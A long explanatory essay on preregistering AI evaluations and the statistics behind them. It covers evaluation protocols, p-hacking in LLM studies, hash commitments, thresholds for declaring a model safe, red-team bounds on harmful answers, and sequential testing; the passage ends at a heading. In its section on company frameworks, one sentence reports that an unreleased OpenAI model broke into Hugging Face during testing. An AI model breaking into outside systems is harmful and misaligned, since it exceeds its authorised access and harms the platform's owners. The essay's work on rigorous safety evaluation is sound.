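*Principles and Guidelines* is the strictest of the three on the choice of metric. It tells researchers not to change the primary outcome after seeing data and, if they must, to report both analyses. Reporting both reveals the change but doesn't control the error rate, because a team that claims success when either analysis passes has two chances of a false positive. The original analysis must therefore remain the test, and the modified one is exploratory unless the team amended the protocol before it knew the comparative results. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges that it offers no evidence that following its guidelines improves research.

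PREP-Eval covers more kinds of evaluation but is less binding. Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered". In their fifth phase, evaluators first take a preliminary look at the full data and may then adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. An evaluator who sees then that B leads on partial credit could make partial credit the main analysis and explain the deviation at the end. Explaining the change is more honest than saying nothing, but a reader would still have to treat the result as exploratory.

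In PREP-Eval, evaluators register their plan before the pilot, so any change they make to it afterward is visible. But they write the plan knowing less and will probably have to change it more often. A plan written after a pilot fits the study better, but the researchers may have tried fifteen prompts and registered only the one that gave the expected answer. Vaccaro would require them to disclose all fifteen, which relies on their honesty.

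NIST has voluntary guidance on benchmarks too. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and no later version seems to have followed. According to the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers objectives and choice of benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysis and reporting. Researchers at Princeton University, in a comment on the draft, describe the first two practices as defining clear objectives and then selecting benchmarks that meet them. They argue that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Setting the objective before selecting the benchmark makes it harder to defend a metric chosen for its result, but a clear objective can still leave several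 metrics to choose from.

An international document covers some of the same topics. Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed their network's first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network is now called NAAIMES, and its guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) concerns automated evaluations. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and so does not cover how to word the final claim. It refers readers to AI 800-2, among other sources, for additional questions about AI agents.

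A government standard for trials with people may be coming. NIST published the initial draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November 2026 and opened it for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### When the plan fixes a bad metric

A protocol that fixes more decisions in advance can also fix more of them wrongly. A team may discover that nearly every attempt fails, so its headline metric barely distinguishes the models, or that one of its ten checks rejects correct repairs. Following the protocol strictly would then give a well-controlled answer to the wrong question. Vaccaro concedes that researchers may sometimes have to report an analysis they now think is inferior, but considers this a smaller problem than a literature whose false positive rate nobody can know.

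A small pilot can prevent many such failures. A model whose true solve rate is only 2% will solve at most one of 30 pilot tasks about 88% of the time, while a model that solves half of all tasks will almost never score that low. The same 30 tasks give little indication of which model will win a close comparison, because the standard error of the gap is about eight points for models that disagree as often as A and B. Even so, the team should keep the pilot tasks out of the main set.

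A pilot is less helpful for choosing a sample size. If two models disagree on 15 of 100 pilot tasks, the true disagreement rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, so the number of shared tasks needed to detect a five-point difference ranges from about 280 to 720. A cautious team plans for the higher figure.

Naming several metrics in advance also protects against one bad choice, but testing them in a fixed order isn't enough, because a useless first metric blocks the tests of all the others. The team can instead split the 5% significance level unequally, with 4% for fully solved tasks and 1% for partial credit, and test partial credit whatever the first result is. To keep 80% power, the test at 4% needs about 7% more tasks than one at 5%, and the test at 1% needs about 49% more.

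Vaccaro says researchers can register a whole set of prompts or settings, in answer to a related complaint that any single one is arbitrary and fixing it proves little about the rest. A team might list three prompts, run both models on all of them, and define the headline metric as the average. It then has to report the result for every prompt, including any on which the model it favoured did badly.

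A plan can also specify changes in advance. In Vaccaro's example, researchers register that they will lengthen the context given to the model by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a reserve set if it exceeds 90%. Both changes depend on how difficult the test is, not on whether the results are the ones the researchers hope for. A protocol can also let the headline metric change partway through the main study, under stricter conditions on who sees which results.

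None of this helps if the team discovers an unforeseen defect only after it knows the comparison. It then has to publish the registered result along with the reason to distrust it, and label the repaired analysis exploratory. If the evaluation involves only models, the team can write a better protocol, collect new tasks and run it again, perhaps within days. A team that has spent a year recruiting 600 people can't easily do that, so the objection to rigid plans is strongest for trials with human participants.

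## Committing in advance when the model can be rerun at will

A team can rerun a model evaluation within days, which lets it repeat a flawed one but also try one out before registering it. In a trial with 600 people, the results don't exist until the participants have done the work, so a protocol dated before recruitment must have come before the results. Anyone can query a released model, so a team can run models A and B on all 500 tasks on Monday, pick the metric on which A leads, deposit the protocol on Tuesday and officially start on Wednesday. The deposit's date is genuine, but outsiders can't tell from it that the team had already run the evaluation.

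### Registering after the results are known

Psychologists use the term *PARKing* for preregistering a study after its results are known, possibly after endless repetition of the experiment (FORRT glossary of research practices). Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, lists such repetition among the ways to make a registered study look successful. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* warns that this kind of fraud is easy to conceal and expects milder versions to be more common than outright fraud.

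Repeating an experiment on a model may cost a dollar and take half a minute, far less than repeating it with human participants. The economist John Horton and colleagues concluded from this that preregistration has little to offer such experiments. But a researcher can try twenty configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) for $20 in ten minutes, and if each has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64%. Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from Horton's, arguing that registration has to discourage searching through configurations because cost no longer does.

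But registration discourages only researchers who register before they search. Vaccaro's template therefore has them attest that data collection has not begun. This makes cheating riskier for their reputation but, as Vaccaro concedes, does not guarantee compliance. Researchers who analyse existing datasets have a similar problem. The Center for Open Science's *Preregistering secondary data analyses, yes you can* advises them to register anyway so that others can judge what they already knew, though that also depends on their honesty.

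Publishing the code doesn't reveal that a researcher privately tried several configurations before choosing one, because the chosen configuration will give the same result when someone reruns it. Testing on new tasks helps if the result was luck, since a configuration that won by chance on one set of tasks has only the usual 5% chance of a false positive on a fresh set. But if the researcher has found a stable quirk in the model, it will carry over to the new tasks. For example, an LLM that mistakes polished prose for machine-written text will make the same mistake on new texts.

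### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose changing the model instead. Researchers freely develop their prompts and analysis on current models. They then register the complete procedure and a list of eligible future models, and run the procedure on the first eligible model released. They can't have searched for a configuration that gives the desired answer on that model, and a quirk of the old model may be absent from the new one.

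The definition of "eligible" has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a release qualifies. Otherwise the researchers can skip an inconvenient model. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming model families and setting limits on price, benchmark score and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover entirely new families.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers, using 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations. In one task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by a person or by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so the correct share of AI reviews is taken to be zero. In the other, the models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Across the full dataset, the second day was lower half the time. Some configurations were neutral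 and others leaned towards the false conclusion, for example by suggesting that generic wording might be a sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it reached a preset threshold. The percentages of usable combinations in this table come from a count of the published results:

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
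| Threshold for a false effect | 3% | 53% |
| False effects among usable combinations of model and configuration | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False effects that recurred on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| False effects that did not recur | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

With so few cases, the true prevention rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 88% for the reviews and from 58% to 84% for the diaries.

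On the diaries, configurations that had produced a false effect produced another on the next model 27% of the time, compared with 24% for all configurations, so picking a configuration for its result gave the researcher almost no advantage. On the reviews, it did help, with rates of 26% for those configurations and 12% for all configurations. Four of the six effects that recurred on the reviews came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once, so some quirks carry over from one model to the next.

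Thomas and colleagues set a low diary threshold so that they could detect small shifts. However, a hundred fair coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Many of the 44 "manipulations" may therefore have been noise, which would not be expected to recur. A conventional one-sided test at the 5% level would have required 59%, and only two combinations reached that. Neither reached 59% again on the next model, but two cases are too few to show how well the method stops a strong manipulation.

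Thomas and colleagues also followed their own procedure. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, when seven configurations produced false effects on the latest model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The first eligible release, xAI's Grok 4.20, came six days later. Only one of the seven effects carried over to it, from a diary prompt run with a high randomness setting.

A researcher who knows the procedure can try to beat it. Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who register either the configuration with the largest false effect or the one that has worked most often so far, and the method still stopped at least 60% of the false effects. When the eligible models were restricted to a single company, this fell to 50% in the worst case, though that figure is based on very few observations. Secretly registering several configurations and reporting whichever succeeds is more dangerous. If each has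 a 27% chance of success, five independent ones give about an 80% chance that at least one will succeed. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and that another registry, OSF, makes registrations public after an embargo.

Waiting for a newer model without registering anything offers much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one of the 11 configurations.

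The procedure doesn't seem to hide real effects. Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. Measuring again with the next model confirmed these effects about as often as measuring again with the same model. The median wait for an eligible release would have been 10.3 days.

Committing to use a model that has not yet been released works when the LLM is an instrument, such as a labeller of texts, and another model can take its place. It can't establish whether model A repairs software better than model B, because the next model released will be neither A nor B. The team comparing them could still register a grading prompt and have the first eligible model released afterwards score both models' repairs. The grader's developer would remain a risk, since its staff can query the model before its release.

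### Sealing the scores and counting every attempt

When the model under study already exists, evaluators can withhold the scores. The Discovery Certification Protocol, which Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, designed for AI agents that do research, combines this with a strict account of every attempt. (He and colleagues' Lock Before Reveal withheld outcomes in a similar way, one batch at a time.)

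One of Ning and colleagues' agents studied 16 versions of a program that makes predictions from data on yacht hulls. It had to complete a table of the versions' performance. It started with the results for two, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. The headline metric was how accurately the completed table captured the effect of each design choice, with 1 as a perfect score. Before the run, the researchers registered the model, its tools and budget, the baseline and the rule for selecting the final output. They froze that output before anyone saw its final score, so nobody could produce several tables and submit the one that scored best. The agent's table scored 0.77, against 0 for the baseline.

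The protocol then checks whether the agent needed its measurements. Ning and colleagues gave 96 fresh agents the same model, starting information and budget, but no new measurements. If any of them had scored within 0.05 of the original 0.77, that would have refuted the claim that the measurements were needed. The best scored 0.46. If each agent had a probability p of succeeding, all 96 would fail with probability (1 − p)⁹⁶. This falls to 1% when p is 4.68%, so Ning and colleagues report 4.68% as an upper limit on p, with 99% confidence. In a separate test, fresh agents that could take measurements reached the target in only 9 of 30 attempts, so the original score was better than that of a typical run.

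Each audit has an error budget, a share of the false positive rate that the researchers allocate in advance. Ning and colleagues divide 5% among seven checks and give 1% to the test with 96 agents. An audit uses up its budget once it starts, even if nobody finishes it.

Suppose that abandoned audits did not count toward the error rate, and that an unfounded claim had a 5% chance of passing any one audit. A team could declare an audit incomplete whenever it was going badly, and start again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass would be 40%, but the team would publish a single audit with a stated error rate of 5%. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because audits can also be abandoned for legitimate reasons, such as a server crashing or an agent running out of time. If every audit counts once it starts, the reason for abandoning it no longer matters. A team that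 wants up to ten audits can allocate an error rate of 0.5% to each, and its total risk stays within 5% however many it abandons. Lower error rates require larger audits. To put an upper limit of 5% on p, a team needs 90 failures in a row at the 1% level, and 135 at the 0.1% level.

In an audit of an agent working with data on dried beans, one of the 96 fresh agents created an extra file, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. After the scores for that stage were known, Ning and colleagues adopted a rule that tolerated the file, and the audit passed. They published both verdicts and labelled the pass exploratory.

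Ning and colleagues ran all these audits themselves and recorded that no formal certificate was issued. A formal audit would need an independent authority to approve the question, hold the sealed test and keep the records. That authority matters because the audits that included all the protocol's tests cost roughly $30 to $60 each, so a team working alone could easily afford to rehearse privately before registering.

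### What a hash commitment proves

Such records need dates that outsiders can check, and a team may want to keep its protocol secret until the evaluation is over. A hash commitment provides both:

1. The team writes the protocol in a file.
2. It puts the file through SHA-256, a public function that turns any file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
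3. It sends the hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the time, or records it in a public log.
4. It runs the evaluation.
5. It publishes the protocol with the results, and anyone can hash the file and compare.

In an example from falsify, a program for making such commitments, a file requires an accuracy of at least 0.85, and the file's hash begins with 9cb2a71b. Lowering the requirement to 0.80 changes the start of the hash to 77559d46, so readers can see that someone has edited the file.

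A matching hash proves that this exact file existed no later than the timestamp, but not when the team first ran the test. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used this method and recorded its hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three of its steps, the blockchain record appeared 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, and only the researchers' own logs indicate that the plan came first. Even a much earlier timestamp wouldn't rule out a private run before it.

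A hash also doesn't ensure that anyone follows the plan. In the same study, the registered protocol called for a lawyer to review part of the classification, but two other AI systems reviewed it instead. The study discloses this change, and the fixed protocol would have let readers notice it even without the disclosure.

A team can also hash ten protocols, one for each metric, and later publish only the one that succeeded. A reader would need to know how many commitments the team made, but a single matching hash doesn't show that.

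### PRML, a small proposal

Cüneyt Öztürk began developing PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), an open format for such commitments, in 2026. Its nine fields include the metric, the threshold, a hash of the dataset and the random seed. The falsify program hashes the completed file, and a public registry can add a timestamp. Öztürk acknowledges that the format does not prevent selective publication. The user also types in the result, so someone could lock a threshold of 0.85 and then invent an accuracy of 0.934.

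Few AI evaluations offer even this much evidence. Reuel and colleagues ask benchmark developers for a publicly verifiable preregistration. Öztürk's funding request on Manifund cites their finding that none of 635 benchmarks had one on record. Öztürk also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and could work out the rule for a good result in only three.

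PRML has hardly any users, however. In May 2026 its founder used the format to commit to a target of three outside contributors within two weeks. sk8ordie84 (2026) reported in *Lock #2* that none came. The registry had also been showing eight organisations or people as having produced commitments, when only two had. By late August the project had no outside funding and no completed paid pilot. In Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, a later request for money to pay a security reviewer, Öztürk says a bigger problem is that people other than him might still not use the format.

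By November, PRML had four implementations, all from the project itself. It also had a registered file type and a place in the UK AI Security Institute's list of extensions for Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, but neither amounts to adoption. Öztürk has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for someone to require a PRML receipt, pay for work that uses the format or build it into another evaluation tool. If nobody does, he will only maintain PRML. His funding page originally gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and a narrower criterion. He changed both in the project's internal records but did not correct the page until 29 August.

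The objection he takes most seriously came from an assurance firm, which told him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A client who trusts the firm's records gains little from a hash. A hash is more useful when the organisation that sets the threshold also runs the test and has an interest in passing.

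## Thresholds for declaring a model safe

Developers who evaluate the safety of their own models usually set the threshold, run the test and benefit from passing. An ordinary significance level gives the public little protection, because it only limits how often developers report an effect that does not exist. In a safety evaluation, the more harmful error is often to declare a danger absent when it is present. A stricter significance level makes that error more likely, because fewer real dangers reach significance.

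### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose researchers test whether an AI system helps novices with a dangerous laboratory task. They give half of 110 participants access to it, and 11 of the 55 people in each group succeed. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run trials of what people gain from AI, and the median trial they discussed also had 110 participants.

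The measured effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +15 percentage points, so the AI could plausibly raise the success rate from 20% to 35%. A smaller trial would have a wider interval and a better chance of finding "no significant uplift". A developer who hopes for that finding therefore has a reason to keep the trial small.

The remedy is to require the trial to show that the effect is acceptably small. Before the trial starts, the team sets a margin, the largest effect it would tolerate. It presumes that the true effect is at least that large, and declares the model safe only if the confidence interval lies entirely below the margin. Only the upper end matters, so the team can use a one-sided 95% upper bound, which falls below the true effect at most 5% of the time. In the example, the estimated effect is 0 and the standard error is 7.6 points, so the bound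 is 0 + 1.645 × 7.6 = 12.5 points. With a margin of 10 points, the model doesn't pass, because the trial is too small to rule out an effect of that size. This result doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

In this test, a false positive means declaring an unsafe model safe, so alpha limits the probability of the more serious error. Power is the probability of declaring a harmless model safe, which gives the developer a reason to run a larger trial. If 20% of people succeed with or without the AI, the trial needs about 200 people per group to reach 80% power with a margin of ten percentage points, and about 790 with a margin of five.

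The non-inferiority claim about models A and B used the same logic. The comparison needs a fixed starting point as well as a fixed margin. If each new model is allowed to add two points to its predecessor's uplift, five releases can add ten points even though each one passes. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed called a similar drift in reference points a "boiling frog" problem.

Even a convincing pass covers only what the researchers tested. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to misuse does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. The same expert distinguished how well people use a model today, which a trial measures, from how well they might use it a few years after its release, which the decision to release often depends on.

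### What zero failures prove

Many safety tests have no control group. The team sends a model n prompts that ask for harmful help and counts the harmful answers. Suppose there are none. If the true rate of harmful answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

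Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 100 prompts and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95%. With 300, it is 0.99%. To claim a rate below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

The protocol should also fix how many failures the model may have. One harmful answer in 300 prompts raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A team that wants to allow one failure and still claim a failure rate below 1% needs 473 prompts.

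*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would still get this clean result 59% of the time. AdvBench is therefore large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% but far too small to rule out rare harms.

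Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. Kaur calculates that a team needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have 80% power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 prompts with no harmful responses are enough to establish that one model's rate is below 1%.

The evidence needed to declare a model safe depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer releases a model only when the expected loss from releasing it is no higher than the expected loss from an unnecessary delay. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall to 1/L. With even starting odds and L = 100, the test has to reduce those odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts with no harmful responses if an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1% and a safe one has a rate of 0.5%, but about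 92,000 if the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%.

The starting odds are a weak point in this rule. A developer who starts from a 1% chance that the model is unsafe needs almost no evidence to satisfy the rule. Kaur's reporting template therefore includes the starting odds and the cost ratio along with the threshold.

The prompts may also provide less information than the same number of independent prompts would. If AdvBench consisted of groups of ten paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the correction for related tasks would reduce 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 270, and the upper bound would roughly double. Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt and did not report how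 many of the 1,640 were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

The bound also does not apply to prompts unlike those in the test. A hundred prompts from an expert attacker who adapts each one to the previous answer count as only one attempt. A failed attempt is good evidence of safety only if the same method usually works on dangerous models and rarely on safe ones. In Kaur's example, a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so one failure multiplies the odds that a model is safe by nine. If the method succeeded against 85% of safe models, one failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Developers often deliberately build a dangerous model that they could use to measure a method's success rate, but according to Kaur they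 almost never report that rate.

Kaur wants evaluators to register the categories of harm, the harm rates the test should be able to detect, how they will sample prompts, and the decision criteria. They would have to register before the decision to deploy the model, but could still do so after seeing the results. The template is stricter on one point, requiring evaluators to choose the smallest detectable effect beforehand. Current reporting falls well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

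### When every metric has to pass

Suppose a team tests five kinds of harm, each with its own margin, and will declare the model safe only if it passes all five tests. The team can use the full 5% level for each test. If the model is dangerous in one category, the team can declare it safe only if that category's test gives a false pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other four tests cannot raise that chance, because the model must pass them too.

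Requiring a model to pass every test makes it harder to clear a harmless one. If five independent tests each have 80% power, a harmless model passes all of them only 33% of the time. To guarantee 80% overall, the team can divide the permitted 20% chance of failing a harmless model equally among the five tests. Each test then needs 96% power, which takes nearly twice as many cases.

Software companies face the same problem when they test changes to a product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the decision rules that Spotify uses for randomized experiments on its users. A *success metric* is one that the company wants to improve, such as minutes of music played. A *guardrail metric* must not get worse by more than a fixed margin. Podcast listening could be a guardrail metric, because extra music listening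 might merely replace it. Under the basic rule, Spotify releases a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric is shown to stay within its margin.

This rule needs a different correction for each kind of metric. Spotify divides alpha among the success metrics, as in the Bonferroni method. It tests each guardrail at the full level but raises the power of every test. For an overall alpha of 5% and power of 80%, the requirements are:

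| What must pass | Alpha for each test | Power for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five metrics | 1% | 80% |
| All five metrics | 5% | 96% |
| One of two success metrics and all five guardrails | 2.5% for success, 5% for guardrails | 96.7% |

With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, a harmless change would pass all of them less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues also simulated Spotify's full decision rule with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. The rule approved a truly good change 32% of the time when they corrected only for false positives, and 86% of the time when they also raised the power of the tests.

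The full rule also blocks a release if any metric gets significantly worse. For some metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, this can be the only check. Like "no significant uplift", it is a weak check when the experiment is small, because a small experiment will miss many real problems. An AI developer that checks for harmful answers only in this way can release a model because its test was too small to detect the harm, whereas a guardrail would require the developer to show that the model is safe on that metric.

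If passing any one of the five harm tests were enough, the team would need a multiple-testing correction such as Bonferroni or Holm. It could still claim safety only in the categories that passed, because a good result on chemical weapons doesn't show that the model is safe on cyberattacks. If the model must pass all five, a developer who expects to fail one category can drop it from the list, so the protocol has to specify both the list and the margins in advance.

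### Thresholds in company frameworks

The largest AI developers write, revise and publish their own frameworks specifying which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The frameworks describe these capability thresholds in words.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. One threshold covers models that could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

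Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The company may wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it.

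The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capabilities could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities could open unprecedented ones. High capabilities require safeguards before release, and Critical capabilities also require them during development. The Decoder reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the document hardly discusses evaluations or how sure the company must be, and so leaves little to hold the company to.

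The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

Companies can still rightly require evidence that a model is safe, rather than wait for proof that it is dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements before it had confirmed the danger. Its *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

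Between those two dates, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company said that most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The rewrite could have changed the threshold so that Astra no longer met it, but OpenAI still applied the Critical label two weeks later.

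Anthropic's threshold for AI research is defined in words, which leaves a lot of room for judgement about whether it has been met. The evaluation organisation METR had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

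Anthropic had changed another threshold, the one for new chemical and biological weapons, just before a release. It made the change on 26 May 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model has to be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist to meet the threshold.

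Anthropic said in its change log that it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card, it called the change a clarification. Critics objected that the new threshold is harder to reach, and that a model could give a team a lot of dangerous help without replacing a top specialist. They also disputed that a lack of such specialists is the only obstacle that matters.

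Anthropic almost certainly had most of the results two days before publication, so it can't be said to have changed the threshold's wording without knowledge of them. But the dates don't show that it changed the wording so that Opus 4.8 would pass. Anthropic concluded that the model did not advance beyond the capabilities of its most capable model, and that finding does not depend only on the new wording. The company could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its verdict on Opus 4.8 under both the old and the new threshold.

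## Looking at results early and changing the sample size

A protocol can fix the metric and the threshold and still leave the team free to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose the team comparing models A and B runs its 500 tasks in batches of 100 and tests for a difference at the 5% level after every batch, stopping to publish as soon as a test is significant. This gives the team five chances of a false positive, although its report may mention only one test.

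### How repeated looks raise the false positive rate

When two models are equally good, the gap between them drifts up and down at random as results come in. A single test after 500 tasks picks up a false lead only if there happens to be one at that moment. With five tests, the team also publishes a lead that appears at task 200 and would have vanished by task 500. The risk is lower than the 22.6% for five independent tests, because each test reuses all the earlier tasks and so tends to agree with the one before. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave these figures for equally spaced looks:

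| Looks | False positive rate, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the overall rate at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

The false positive rate reaches 37% with 100 looks and passes 50% with 1,000. A team that can keep adding data and testing indefinitely is certain to find a significant difference eventually, because random drift measured in standard errors will cross any fixed threshold.

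Pocock also surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials. In 33 of the trials, they had analysed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 investigators who said whether they had a stopping rule, 22 had none. Checking results early is even easier in an AI evaluation, where software can display a running score after every task.

### Planned looks

Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and test at the same stricter level each time, as in the last column of the table. For five looks that level is 0.0158. Bonferroni would require 0.01 because it does not account for the overlap between looks.

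Pocock illustrated the rule with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, analysed as if the investigators had planned five looks. At the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. That difference would have been significant in a single test, with a p-value of about 0.04, but it was not significant under the five-look rule. Pocock called the advantage interesting but inconclusive.

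Many clinicians find such a verdict hard to accept, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, which also objects that Pocock's rule makes it fairly easy to stop on little data. O'Brien and Fleming's rule deals with both complaints by being very strict early and close to 5% at the end. If A and B disagree on 21 of every 100 tasks, the two rules require these splits of the disputed tasks, meaning those that only one model solves:

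| Tasks run | Disputed tasks | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 0.0158: 17 to 4 | 0.000005: 21 to 0 |
| 200 | 42 | 0.0158: 30 to 12 | 0.0013: 32 to 10 |
| 300 | 63 | 0.0158: 42 to 21 | 0.0085: 43 to 20 |
| 400 | 84 | 0.0158: 54 to 30 | 0.0228: 53 to 31 |
| 500 | 105 | 0.0158: 66 to 39 | 0.0417: 64 to 41 |

The O'Brien-Fleming column requires a lead of 21 to 23 tasks at every look. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains that Pocock's rule keeps the required lead constant in standard errors, while O'Brien and Fleming's keeps the accumulated lead constant. A lead of 21 is overwhelming among 21 disputed tasks but only moderately surprising among 105. In this example, the final requirement of 64 to 41 is the same as for a single test, so the four early looks put the team at almost no disadvantage.

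Pocock's rule requires a larger sample than O'Brien and Fleming's if the study runs to the end. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives an example with three looks and 90% power. Pocock's rule makes the maximum sample 15% larger than a single test would need, while O'Brien and Fleming's makes it less than 2% larger. But if the true effect is as large as planned, many studies stop early, so the average sample is 72% of the single-test size under Pocock's rule and 80% under O'Brien and Fleming's.

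These levels apply when the team knows in advance when it will look. A team whose model provider limits queries per day may not know how many tasks it will have finished by each Friday, but it can use *alpha spending*, a method due to Lan and DeMets. The protocol specifies a function that sets how much of the 5% the team may have used once a given share of the data is in. In the simplest version, the two shares are equal. If the first look comes after 30% of the tasks, the team may use 1.5% and tests at that level. If the second comes after 70%, the running total may rise to 3.5%, so the team can use another 2 percentage points. It can test at a slightly higher level, about 2.4%, because some of the false positives at that look would already have stopped the study at the first. The last look gets the remaining 1.5 points. The team can schedule looks around holidays or outages, but not around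 the results. If it adds a look because A is close to the threshold, the 5% limit no longer strictly holds.

None of these rules corrects the exaggerated estimates that come from stopping early. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulated trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, using Pocock's rule with up to ten looks. The estimated effect averaged 0.53 in trials that reached significance and 0.45 across all trials. Statisticians have methods for reducing this bias, but researchers rarely use them.

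### Stopping for futility

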